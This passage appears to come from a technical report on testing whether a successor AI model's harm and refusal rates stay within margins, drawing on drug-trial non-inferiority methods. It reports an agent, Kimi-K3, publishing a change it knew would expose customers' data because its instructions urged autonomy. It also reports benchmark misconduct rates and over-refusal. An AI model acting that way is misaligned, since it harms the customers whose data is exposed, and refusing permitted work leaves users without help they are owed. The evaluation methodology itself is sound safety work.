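Gringras then tested the answer format directly, with 220 questions that five models answered both as multiple choice and in their own words. Open answers scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on a general knowledge test. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so these gaps reflect both the format and the scoring method.

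The answer format can reverse a comparison between models. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice, but Opus won by 75% to 60% with open answers. If the reference results come from a multiple-choice benchmark and the new product produces free text, the developer should measure the reference again in free text before comparing the two.

### Instructions and roles

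Realistic coding software can change how safely a model behaves even when the task stays the same. In V3AST-Bench, GLM-5.3 failed 28.4% of tasks in the minimal program Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex, although it completed the same share of the tasks' harmless counterparts in both. For the other ten models, the gap between their best and worst software was much smaller, at 6 to 15 percentage points.

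Feng and colleagues trace some failures to Codex's standing instructions, which tell the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. In one run, Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that a change would expose customers' data and raised the option of pausing. It then cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, the model stopped.

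The role a prompt assigns can matter as much. In two ODCV-Bench scenarios, the agent must check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. This is only one pair of scenarios, but a 62-point gap between such similar tasks makes it hard to trust that results from one product will hold in another.

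### Willingness to refuse and ability to discriminate

A refusal rate can rise because a model has become better at recognizing harmful requests or because it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. It needs the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, H, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, F. Then:

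d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful from harmless requests, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

These quantities correspond closely to the slope and intercept of a refusal curve. Put harmless requests at x = −½ on a severity scale and harmful ones at x = +½. The two equations then rearrange to:

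z(refusal rate) = −c + d′x

The intercept is −c and the slope is d′. Replacing z with the log odds gives the logistic curve, with coefficients roughly 1.7 times as large. Changing c shifts the curve sideways, and changing d′ changes its steepness. Near a refusal rate of 50%, a change of 0.25 in c changes the rate by about 10 percentage points.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests. They tested 22 configurations of 17 open models, running some models with reasoning both on and off. The image clearly changed the refusal threshold, c, in 17 configurations, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. In 14 of the 22, it moved the refusal rate for either the harmless or the harmful requests by more than 10 percentage points.

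With the image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 became less willing to refuse requests but distinguished harmful from harmless ones about as well as before. Its refusal rate fell from 61.8% to 29.3% on harmful requests and from 20.9% to 4.8% on harmless ones. From these rates, c rises from 0.25 to 1.10 while d′ stays at about 1.1. Results on harmful requests alone could be mistaken for a decline in the model's ability to recognize harm.

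The slope did not always stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in d′ in 11 configurations, a fall in 8 and a rise in 3. The image also affected closely related models differently. It made Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct much stricter and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model of the same size and family, looser by about the same amount, so a developer couldn't have predicted one model's change from the other's.

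System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, also mainly affect willingness. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of clarity: vague, explicit, and explicit with a default action for unclear cases. The average c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36 as the prompts became clearer. The average d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, which did not differ significantly. At those averages, models would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones with the vaguest prompts, and about 80% and 6% with the clearest.

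In all 13 models, prompts to prioritize refusing gave a lower c than prompts to answer directly, by 0.25 on average. The kind of prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect on d′, while the choice of model had very large effects on both c and d′. There is less evidence for the newest models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the three frontier models only 28 to 30 requests each.

### What this implies for borrowing

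All nine updates in ODCV-Bench changed the observed misconduct rate by at least 1.2 percentage points. This is evidence against using an informative prior as narrow as the one in the darunavir design, which stays within about 1 percentage point of the adult curve. Even giving such a prior a weight of 0.1, meaning a 10% chance that it applies, would be hard to defend.

A better informative part would be as wide as the changes that past updates have produced. ODCV-Bench gives a rough estimate of that width, excluding Claude Opus because a rate of zero has no log odds. The other eight changes in log odds have a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.64, or about 0.55 after removing the part that sampling error explains. If the predecessor has a 30% misconduct rate, a standard deviation of 0.55 gives a 95% probability that the successor's rate is between about 12% and 56%.

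Such a prior contains little information. Near a rate of 30%, n independent prompts estimate the log odds with a variance of about 1/(0.21n). Setting this equal to the prior's variance of 0.55² gives n = 16. Even a result from a million prompts on the predecessor would provide only about as much information about the successor as testing it on 16 prompts. This figure is only an illustration based on eight updates on one benchmark, and a developer with records of its own past updates should use those instead. If the typical change were half as large, the old result would be equivalent to about 63 prompts, still few for an automated test.

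A normal distribution also makes very large changes too unlikely. Moving GLM-5.3 from Mini-SWE-agent to Codex raised its log odds of failure by 2.1, almost four times the typical change above. So the prior still needs a wider second component, though it need not be as vague as the one in the darunavir design.

When the same model moves to a new setting, the evidence from prompts and images suggests that the slope carries over better than the intercept. Cai and colleagues give both coefficients the same weight, but a developer could instead center the severity scale on the middle of the tested interval, use a wide prior for the intercept and borrow more from the old results for the slope. The blank image typically changed c by about 0.5, or 0.9 in log odds, so by the same calculation an old intercept would provide only as much information as about six prompts. For a new model version, borrowing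 either coefficient is poorly supported, because models differ widely in both.

These figures support giving the predecessor's results zero weight when an automated judge scores the answers. Sixteen prompts' worth of information would hardly affect a test with 400 requests, and leaving it out removes the risk that the predecessor's results help an unsafe successor pass. Borrowing makes more sense when each observation takes hours of a specialist's time, but those tests also have the fewest past updates from which to estimate how much results change.

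## Setting the margin, the direction and the number of prompts

If the prior gives no weight to the predecessor's results, a pass must be based on new answers from the successor. The number of answers needed depends on how large an increase in harm the test must rule out and whether a decrease also counts as a difference.

### One direction or two

For a harm-rate curve, the usual question is whether the successor is worse. The developer therefore reverses the subtraction in Cai and colleagues' hypotheses and tests whether the successor's rate minus the predecessor's stays below the margin at every point. EMA's draft guideline similarly describes a comparison for "non-inferior safety", which has to show that a drug does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. Two-sided comparisons are for showing that two drugs, such as a biological medicine and a copy of it,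 are equivalent.

A model can pass a one-sided harm test by refusing everything. Excess refusal is also a problem in practice. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, according to the 2026 article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

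It is better to run two one-sided tests, one on the harm-rate curve for harmful requests and one on the refusal curve for harmless requests, and to require a pass on both. A two-sided test on the harm-rate curve alone would miss a successor that keeps the same harm rate but refuses twice as many harmless requests, and it would also fail a successor for becoming safer. The refusal margin can be wider if the company accepts some excess refusal, as Anthropic did when it deliberately set Fable 5.1's filters to block some harmless uses.

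Requiring a successor to pass both tests does not raise the type I error rate, since a successor that is unacceptable on either curve must still pass the test for that curve, but it does reduce power. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an unchanged successor passes both only 64% of the time. Restoring overall power to 80% takes about a third more prompts in each test.

A one-sided test is enough for a claim that harm is no higher than before, but a claim about how much harm there is, or what it looks like, needs a two-sided test of the harm rate. Suppose specialists described how model A fails, and the company built a monitor to catch those failures. If the harm rate then fell from 30% with model A to 10% with model B, that would be good news, but it would also show that model B handles the requests differently, so the specialists' description may be out of date.

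The two margins in a two-sided test need not be equal. For harm rates, a developer could reasonably allow a rise of 2 points and a fall of 10. EMA notes, however, that equivalence margins for drugs usually have to be symmetric, and *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 3 points for both its one-sided and two-sided tests.

### Why one absolute margin fails

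A harm-rate curve often starts near zero and climbs. A margin of 5 percentage points allows a modest rise from 40% to 45%, but it also allows a sixfold rise from 1% to 6%. A ratio margin, such as "no more than double", works better at low rates but worse at high ones. It allows 40% to become 80%, and it sets no limit when the starting rate is above 50%.

*Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) recommends choosing a rule that gives a margin for every possible reference rate. It proposes transforming each rate p to arcsin(√p) and limiting the difference between the two results. This difference has no everyday meaning, but the margins it gives fall between those of the other two rules. The table shows the highest successor rate each rule allows when all three are set to allow 10% for a predecessor rate of 5%.

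| Predecessor's rate | Plus 5 points | Double | Arcsine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% | 40% | 28% |
| 40% | 45% | 80% | 50% |

Doctors have at least once chosen a margin close to the one the arcsine rule gives. The OVIVA trial compared antibiotics by mouth with antibiotics by drip for bone and joint infections. Its investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on the drip and would accept 10% in those on tablets. When the overall failure rate was 12.5%, they raised the acceptable rate on tablets to 20%. Keeping the difference fixed would have allowed 17.5%, keeping the ratio fixed 25%, and the arcsine rule 19.5%.

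An unexpectedly low rate is a bigger problem. In the ISAR-SAFE trial of a drug given after heart stents, far fewer patients than expected had a bad outcome. The treatment easily met its absolute margin, but the data were compatible with a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators did not conclude that it was non-inferior.

In *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*, Quartagno, Chan and colleagues (2023) let the margin for D3, a trial of a two-drug HIV treatment for children, depend on how often the standard three-drug treatment failed. With clinicians, they set the margin at 10 percentage points if the virus returned in 9% or more of the children on three drugs, 8 points if it returned in 5%, and 5 points if it returned in 1%. In a made-up result with 2 failures among 166 children on three drugs and 9 among 166 on two, the 95% confidence interval for the increase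 in the failure rate runs from 0.4 to 8.0 points. The upper limit is below a fixed 10-point margin but above the varying margin, which is 5.2 points when the three-drug failure rate is 1.2%.

AI developers should copy the method but not the numbers. Even D3's rule allows a 1% rate to rise to 6%. Its clinicians accepted that because the children who bear the added risk may also find a two-drug treatment easier to tolerate. When a chatbot gives harmful answers more often, the people harmed are often not the ones who benefit from the new model.

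A whole-curve test can use any such rule. Let g(p) be the highest successor rate that the developer will accept when the predecessor's rate is p. The hypotheses become:

H₀: p_successor(x) ≥ g(p_predecessor(x)) for at least one x in the interval

H₁: p_successor(x) < g(p_predecessor(x)) for every x in the interval

Setting g(p) = p + ε gives the one-sided test with a fixed margin. For AI harm rates, a sensible choice is the lower of 2p and p + 5 percentage points, which allows 2% at a rate of 1% and 45% at a rate of 40%. This limit needs a floor, because at a rate of zero it would also be zero, and no amount of data could then produce a pass. One candidate for the floor is 0.1%, the limit for the top grade in *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. *AILuminate* defines its lower grades by ratios to a reference system's rate, and describes 0.5 to 1.5 times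 that rate as similar. Those grades classify a measured score, so they are not equivalence tests.

The developer fixes g in advance, but the margin it produces depends on an estimate of the predecessor's curve. Quartagno and colleagues found that this can inflate the type I error rate. In D3, they could control the error rate with a gradual rule but not with one that jumped or changed steeply between levels. Under a rule like that, a small error in the estimated rate can change the margin greatly. In the Bayesian version, a developer can draw both curves from their posteriors and apply g to each draw of the predecessor's curve, so that the result accounts for uncertainty in the margin. The developer should still check the error rate by simulation.

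### Weighting by severity

The rules above treat every harmful answer alike. A severity-weighted score multiplies the rate for each class of harm by a weight and adds the results. Suppose minor, serious and severe harms have weights of 1, 10 and 100. A predecessor with rates of 4%, 0.5% and 0.01% scores 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. A successor with rates of 2%, 0.5% and 0.03% also scores 10 (2 + 5 + 3), even though its rate of severe harm is three times as high.

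A weighted score is still useful for catching changes that a simple rate misses, such as GLM's update in ODCV-Bench, where average severity halved and the misconduct rate barely moved. But the most severe class needs its own margin so that improvements elsewhere cannot offset a regression there. Important categories of harm also need their own margins, because an overall margin would miss a regression in one category. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "perform similarly" to its earlier models overall, with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

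### Who sets the margin

EMA's draft calls for safety margins based on clinical judgment, such as an acceptable increase in risk. Its 2005 guideline on the same subject warned that "no rule can be provided that covers all clinical situations". FDA tried a uniform rule for harm in its 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs, which expected companies to show before approval that the drug did not multiply the risk of serious heart problems by 1.8 or more. Whether they needed a further trial after approval depended on a second threshold of 1.3. FDA (2020) issued a draft to replace that guidance, and AJMC's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on T2D Medication Safety Trials* reported that the draft no longer asked every company to rule out a specific degree of risk.

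A developer can work backward from the number of additional harmful answers it would tolerate:

margin = tolerable additional harmful answers ÷ number of requests of the tested kind

Suppose a product receives 200,000 such requests a month and the predecessor's harm rate is 1%. A margin of 5 percentage points would allow 10,000 more harmful answers a month, and letting the rate double would allow 2,000 more. If the developer would tolerate only 400 more, the margin is 0.2 percentage points. This calculation works only if the test requests resemble the real ones. For harms where a single success is enough, such as help with a weapon, the developer should instead start from the chance that a determined attacker succeeds within a realistic number of attempts.

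The team that wants to release the successor shouldn't choose the margin, since a wider margin makes release easier. Specialists in the harm, such as child-safety or biosecurity experts, can better judge what an increase would mean, and someone accountable for the product's safety should approve the figure. Statisticians can then report how many prompts the test needs. If that is more than the developer can run, it should look for other evidence instead of widening the margin.

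### Margins fixed after the fact

AI researchers have used margins from the 2 points that Gringras registered to the 10 points in *NOLLI* (2026), which compared models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean. All 12 models that *NOLLI* tested passed with the 10-point margin, including four with statistically significant gaps of up to 4.8 points. A gap of that size may be acceptable for puzzles, but few people would ignore a 4.8-point rise in harmful answers.

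*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) set a margin of 0.02 on its accuracy score and later found that retraining the same model with different random seeds changed the score by about 0.02. Random variation is a reasonable basis for setting a margin on accuracy, but a developer cannot use it to decide how much additional harm is tolerable. The paper also reports the smallest margin at which each pair would pass.

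Many people never set a margin. None of the 16 claims about compressed models that Singh audited had one. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number that was itself a measured result. Of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess, 10 rested on enough test items for a 2-point margin, so too little data was not the main problem.

The audit also showed how much the result depends on the margin. For ten days, Singh's published count had four claims falling short, because the analysis had used each source's own largest reported difference as its margin. With the 2-point margin registered in advance, only one fell short. Cai and colleagues' darunavir margin has a similar flaw, since they derived it from the curves it was meant to test. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use tools, added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the results were known,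 and properly labeled that analysis exploratory.

### How many prompts a rare harm needs

Suppose the developer already knows the predecessor's harm rate precisely and wants to show that the successor's has not doubled. For a one-sided test with 5% type I error and 80% power, the usual approximation is:

n = [1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p₁ − p)²

Here p₁ is the lowest unacceptable rate and p is the successor's true rate. The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. If the predecessor's rate is 1% and the successor is unchanged, p₁ is 2% and p is 1%, which gives about 990 prompts. The successor would then pass with at most 12 harmful answers. About 10 are expected if the rate is unchanged and about 20 if it has doubled.

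The table gives the number of prompts for other rates and for two less favorable situations. In the third column, the developer measures both models on separate sets of prompts. In the last column, the predecessor's rate is known but the successor's true rate is 1.5 times as high, which is still within the margin.

| Predecessor's rate | Rate known, successor unchanged | Both measured, successor unchanged (per model) | Rate known, successor 1.5 times as high |
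|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83 | 230 | 370 |
| 1% | 990 | 2,550 | 4,400 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 25,700 | 45,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 257,000 | 451,000 |

Each tenfold fall in the rate of harmful answers means the test needs about ten times as many prompts, because it depends on the number of harmful answers it collects. A wide absolute margin can require far fewer prompts because it rules out only large increases. Ruling out a rise from 1% to 6% takes about 90 prompts, while the 0.2-point margin from the product example would take about 17,300.

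The last column matters because updates usually change behavior at least a little. A developer who plans the test assuming the successor will behave identically will often fail one that is slightly worse but still acceptable.

The required sample size depends on whether the margin is a difference or a ratio, even when both give the same limit. Quartagno and colleagues calculated the size of a trial with an expected rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, using a stricter 2.5% error rate and 90% power. The trial needed 400 patients per group with a difference margin, 568 with the arcsine rule and 832 with a ratio. With a ratio of two, any error in the estimated reference rate is doubled in the limit.

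Requiring a perfect score saves prompts but fails most good models. If the successor gives no harmful answers to 149 prompts, the developer can rule out a 2% rate of harmful answers at the 5% significance level. But a successor whose rate is unchanged at 1% would pass only 22% of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight sets of safety tests and finds them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur also calculates that even a fixed set of 100,000 prompts with no harmful answers would shift the odds between a harm rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

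A stronger attack often helps more than additional prompts. If an attack raises the predecessor's harm rate to 30%, about 140 prompts can rule out a rise to 40%. This is a good reason to include the upper part of the curve, where attackers make many attempts. The lower part is still needed, because two models can respond alike to a strong attack and differently to ordinary requests.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a given request is to produce harm with only 5% of the usual samples, by steering the model toward harmful answers and correcting for the steering statistically. This reduces the number of attempts needed at each request, but the developer still needs enough different requests, because repeated attempts at the same ones add less information. In the earlier example of a predecessor whose failures cluster in certain requests,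 990 answers from ten attempts at each of 99 requests provide only about as much information as 540 answers to separate requests.

These numbers are all for a single point on the curve. If the developer tests five points separately with 80% power at each, and the results are independent, an unchanged successor passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all five to 80% takes about 80% more prompts at each point. Fitting a curve reduces the number of prompts needed, provided that the formula for the curve is right, because the results at each point also help estimate neighboring points.

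### Giving both models the same prompts

When a developer has to measure both models, giving them the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce harm from any model, and with separate sets, one model may get more of them by chance. With a shared set, only prompts on which the two models' results differ affect the estimated difference.

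Singh gives a formula for this. Score each prompt +1 if only the successor fails, −1 if only the predecessor fails, and 0 if they agree. If the models have the same overall rate, the variance of these scores equals d, the share of prompts on which they disagree. With a margin of m, the number of prompts is:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Singh estimated d from 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on one task, measuring accuracy rather than harm. The median disagreement was 12%, but the median net difference was only 2.2 points because most changes in opposite directions canceled out. With d = 0.12 and m = 0.02, the formula gives about 1,855 prompts. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would have required about 7,700 prompts per model.

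Singh applies a formula for a one-sided test to two-sided equivalence. The value 1.645 is correct for each of the two one-sided tests, as the appendix explains, but 0.842 gives each test an 80% chance of passing, and equivalence requires both to pass. As a result, 1,855 prompts give only 60% power when the true difference is zero. Reaching 80% requires 1.282 instead of 0.842, which raises the number to about 2,570. The same correction raises the 2,730 mathematics problems in the earlier example of two compressed models to about 3,780. The ten adequately sized claims in the audit still have enough items.

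Harder tests do not necessarily need more prompts. Singh's formula gave 749 prompts for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 2,164 for the easier MMLU, because compressed models disagreed with their originals less often on GPQA. A developer therefore has to measure the disagreement rate, d, in a pilot. A new model version may differ from its predecessor far more than a compressed copy differs from its original. In V3AST-Bench, Opus 4.6 and 4.8 disagreed on 234 of 719 task-software combinations, or 33%, and nearly all of the differences were improvements. With that much disagreement, a one-sided test with a 2-point margin would need about 5,000 prompts.

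Singh's formula underestimates the number of prompts needed for rare harms, because the two models disagree on more prompts as the successor gets worse. If both models have a 1% harm rate, half of each model's failures occur on the same prompts, and the margin is 1 percentage point, the formula gives about 620 prompts. Allowing for the greater disagreement at a successor rate of 2% raises this to about 1,000. Pairing still helps, since about 1,600 prompts would be needed if failures overlapped only by chance.

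Comparing paired answers can also show changes that don't appear in the overall rate. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different items right. If a harm rate stays at 5% while the failures move to different requests, a specialist's account of where the old model fails no longer applies to the new one. A developer whose source result depends on which requests fail should also set a limit on how often the two models' answers disagree. Some disagreement comes from random sampling, so running the predecessor twice on the same prompts gives a baseline for that limit.

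## A worked test of a successor model

This example is an illustration with invented models and numbers. A developer knows how often a predecessor model gives harmful answers at five levels of pressure, numbered 0 to 4, and wants to check that its successor is not much worse. The predecessor's harm rate p at level x follows the curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.6 + 0.8x

This gives harm rates of 1.0%, 2.2%, 4.7%, 10.0% and 19.8%. The developer tests the successor on 400 independent prompts at each level, or 2,000 in all. The margin is a one-sided 5 percentage points, so only an increase counts against the successor. A fixed margin is too loose at level 0, where it allows a rise from 1% to 6%, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

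The developer starts with a flat prior, treating every harm rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k harmful answers to 400 prompts, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 401 − k (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). The successor passes a level if there is a posterior probability above 0.95 that its harm rate is less than 5 percentage points above the predecessor's. It must pass all five levels.

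### Why this is a maximum-deviation test

The increase is below 5 points at all five levels exactly when the largest increase is below 5 points. The rule therefore tests the maximum deviation, but at five separate levels instead of along a continuous interval. It doesn't require a formula for the successor's curve, so it suits pressure levels that have an order but no natural unit.

The level-by-level rule calculates five probabilities, whereas Cai and colleagues calculate a single probability that the whole curve stays within the margin. If each of the five were 0.96, the probability that all five increases were below the margin would be 0.96⁵, or 0.82. Requiring 0.95 for the whole curve is therefore stricter, and in this example it would lower an unchanged successor's chance of passing by a few percentage points.

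As with the separate tests for harm and refusal, requiring a pass at every level does not raise the type I error rate. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives the general theorem. Software for comparing models, such as *evalci* (2026), can correct for multiple comparisons, but doing so here would be a mistake because it would make each level needlessly harder to pass.

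The error rate reaches 5% only if the successor is at the margin at one level and passes easily at the others. A successor exactly 5 points worse at all five levels would have to pass by chance at every level, which would happen less than once in a million tests. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) describes this as the downside of requiring every test to pass, since the error rate is usually well below the intended one and the extra caution reduces power.

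### Successor A: nothing has changed

Successor A has exactly the same true curve as the predecessor. Testing it is like comparing two samples from the same model to see how much difference chance alone produces, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

For now, assume that the developer knows the predecessor's curve exactly. At level 4, the limit is 19.8% + 5 points = 24.8%. If the successor's true rate were at the limit, its observed rate would have a standard error of:

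√(0.248 × 0.752 / 400) = 2.16 percentage points

To pass, the observed rate must be about 1.645 standard errors below the limit, which is 24.8 − 1.645 × 2.16 = 21.2%, or at most 84 harmful answers out of 400. A spreadsheet confirms this cutoff. For 84 harmful answers, BETA.DIST(0.2478, 85, 317, TRUE) gives a posterior probability of 0.959 that the true rate is below the limit. The corresponding formula for 85 harmful answers gives 0.947.

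| Level | Predecessor's rate | Limit | Standard error at the limit (points) | Most harmful answers allowed | Chance of passing at the limit | Chance that A passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 1.19 | 15 | 3.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 7.2% | 1.29 | 20 | 5.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 9.7% | 1.48 | 29 | 5.1% | 99% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 15.0% | 1.78 | 48 | 5.2% | 92% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 24.8% | 2.16 | 84 | 4.3% | 75% |

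The hand calculation gives the correct maximum at every level except level 0, where it allows 16 harmful answers instead of 15. Normal approximations are least reliable when few answers are harmful. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The worst-case type I error rate is 5.2%, at level 3. It is slightly above 5% because a threshold on a posterior probability does not fix the error rate exactly, and the count of harmful answers must be a whole number.

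At level 4, A gives an average of 79.1 harmful answers to 400 prompts, with a standard deviation of 7.97. The limit is 84 harmful answers, but the calculation uses 84.5 because counts are whole numbers. This gives (84.5 − 79.1) / 7.97 = 0.67, or about a 75% chance of passing. Multiplying the chances at all five levels gives an overall power of 69%, so a successor identical to its predecessor would fail nearly a third of the time, mostly because of level 4.

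A common shortcut overstates the power by using the standard error at A's true rate, which is 1.99 points at level 4, 1.50 at level 3 and 1.06 at level 2. At level 4, 5/1.99 − 1.645 = 0.87, which corresponds to 81% power, and the same calculation for all levels gives an overall power of 77%. These figures are too high because the test has to rule out a higher rate than A's, and observed rates vary more at that higher rate (24.8% rather than 19.8% at level 4).

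All of these figures depend on the prompts being independent, and rewordings of the same request are not. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question in two of the study's three sets, and treated the question as the unit of analysis because answers to paraphrases are correlated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of such correlation on a test of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The true standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated as if all 2,500 questions were independent. If the prompts at level 4 were as strongly related and the developer ignored this, the type I error there would rise to about 19%.

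### Successor B: the same average, a steeper curve

Successor B's curve is log(p / (1 − p)) = −6.2 + 1.3x. Successor B is safer than the predecessor at low pressure and more harmful at high pressure.

| Level | Predecessor | Successor B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.8 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.7% | −1.4 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 2.7% | −2.1 |
| 3 | 10.0% | 9.1% | −0.9 |
| 4 | 19.8% | 26.9% | +7.1 |
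| Average | 7.5% | 7.9% | +0.4 |

A pooled test combines all 2,000 answers and compares the average harm rates. B's average has a standard error of 0.56 points, and its expected value of 7.9% is about eight standard errors below the limit of 12.5%, so B is practically certain to pass. If the observed rates equalled the true ones, B would pass even with a margin of 1.5 points, since 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.56 = 1.3. More prompts would not make B fail, because the true average has changed by only 0.4 points.

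The level-by-level test gives the opposite result. B's true rate at level 4 is 2.11 points above the limit, with a standard error of 2.22 points. If the observed rate equals the true one, the probability that B is within the margin is the chance that a standard normal value falls below −2.11/2.22 = −0.95. That is about 0.17, well below the 0.95 needed to pass. To pass level 4, B would have to give no more than 84 harmful answers when about 108 are expected, which happens about once in 250 tests.

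In real tests too, an average can pass when one of its parts does not. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, software that let models reason in steps and use tools passed the equivalence test overall, but not on the benchmark of whether models refuse the right requests. Kaplan deliberately changed two open models by training them on harmful advice. This mainly increased self-interested behavior and compliance with harmful requests, which a single score across all the questions would not have shown. Those averages combined different kinds of behavior instead of levels of pressure, but averaging can hide a difference in the same way in both cases.

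### When the old curve is also an estimate

A developer never knows the predecessor's curve exactly. Suppose it comes from 400 prompts per level, the same number as for the successor. At level 4, the predecessor's observed rate then has a standard error of 1.99 points. For a successor exactly at the margin, the observed difference between the models has a standard error of:

√(2.16² + 1.99²) = 2.94 percentage points

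A developer who ignores the uncertainty in the old curve subtracts 1.645 × 2.16 = 3.55 points from the 5-point margin and passes any successor whose observed increase is below 1.45 points. A successor that is really 5 points worse passes if chance lowers its observed increase by more than 3.55 points. That is 1.21 standard errors of the difference (3.55/2.94), so this successor passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

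Testing the predecessor on more prompts reduces the problem:

| Predecessor prompts at level 4 | Predecessor's standard error (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) | Type I error if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.99 | 2.94 | 11% |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 2.38 | 6.8% |
| 6,400 | 0.50 | 2.22 | 5.5% |

Medical researchers make the same mistake when they compare patients on a new treatment with a survival curve from earlier patients. Danzer, Feld and colleagues (2022), in *Reference curve sampling variability in one–sample log–rank tests*, simulated trials in which the earlier and new groups were the same size and their survival did not differ. Because the standard test treats the old curve as exact, it found a difference in 14% to 17% of trials instead of the intended 5%. With 16 times as many earlier patients as new ones, the rate was about 6%. Using more patients in both groups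 did not solve the problem, because the error rate depends on the size of the old group relative to the new one.

The fix is to use the standard error of the difference, which is √2 × 1.99 = 2.82 points for two models with the same true rate at level 4. The observed increase must then be below 5 − 1.645 × 2.82 = 0.37 points. An unchanged successor meets this condition about 55% of the time.

| Level | Standard error of the difference (points) | Largest observed increase allowed (points) | Chance that A passes |
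|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 3.8 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 3.3 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 | 76% |
| 4 | 2.82 | 0.4 | 55% |

Overall power falls to about 40%, so this design would fail an unchanged successor more often than not. Raising the power to 80% would take about 860 prompts per level for each model. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce that number if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

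The developer could also distribute the prompts better, because levels 0 and 1 have far more than they need. With 200 prompts at each of those levels, 300 at level 2, 500 at level 3 and 800 at level 4, the total for each model is still 2,000, but the power rises to a little under 60%.

Another option is to turn the limits into fixed standards before testing the successor, for example "no more than 24.8% at level 4". Eichler, Bloechl‐Daum and colleagues (2016), in *Threshold‐crossing*, propose something similar for drugs that researchers cannot test in a randomized trial. The researchers would set a threshold from earlier patients' results, agree on it with regulators, and only then give the new drug to a single group. How far the threshold should be from the earlier result depends partly on how accurate and precise that result is.

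With a fixed standard, the simpler calculation and its 69% power apply again, but a pass shows only that the successor's rate is below 24.8%, not that it is within 5 points of the predecessor's. If the predecessor's true rate was 17% and its measured rate was 19.8%, a successor could meet the standard and still be more than 7 points worse than the predecessor.

Using the lowest plausible value for the predecessor would guard against this, but an unchanged successor would then pass at level 4 only about 20% of the time. The lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval around 19.8% is 16.5%, which gives a standard of 21.5%. Using the standard error of the difference protects against the same error and passes an unchanged successor 55% of the time.

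### Adding a prior or a fitted curve

An informative prior would make the test easier to pass. Suppose again that the old curve is known, and that the developer replaces the flat prior at level 4 with one centered on the predecessor's 19.8% and given the weight of 100 prompts. The successor could then give up to 88 harmful answers and still pass, instead of 84. An unchanged successor's chance of passing level 4 would rise from 75% to 88%, but the type I error there would rise from 4.3% to about 11%.

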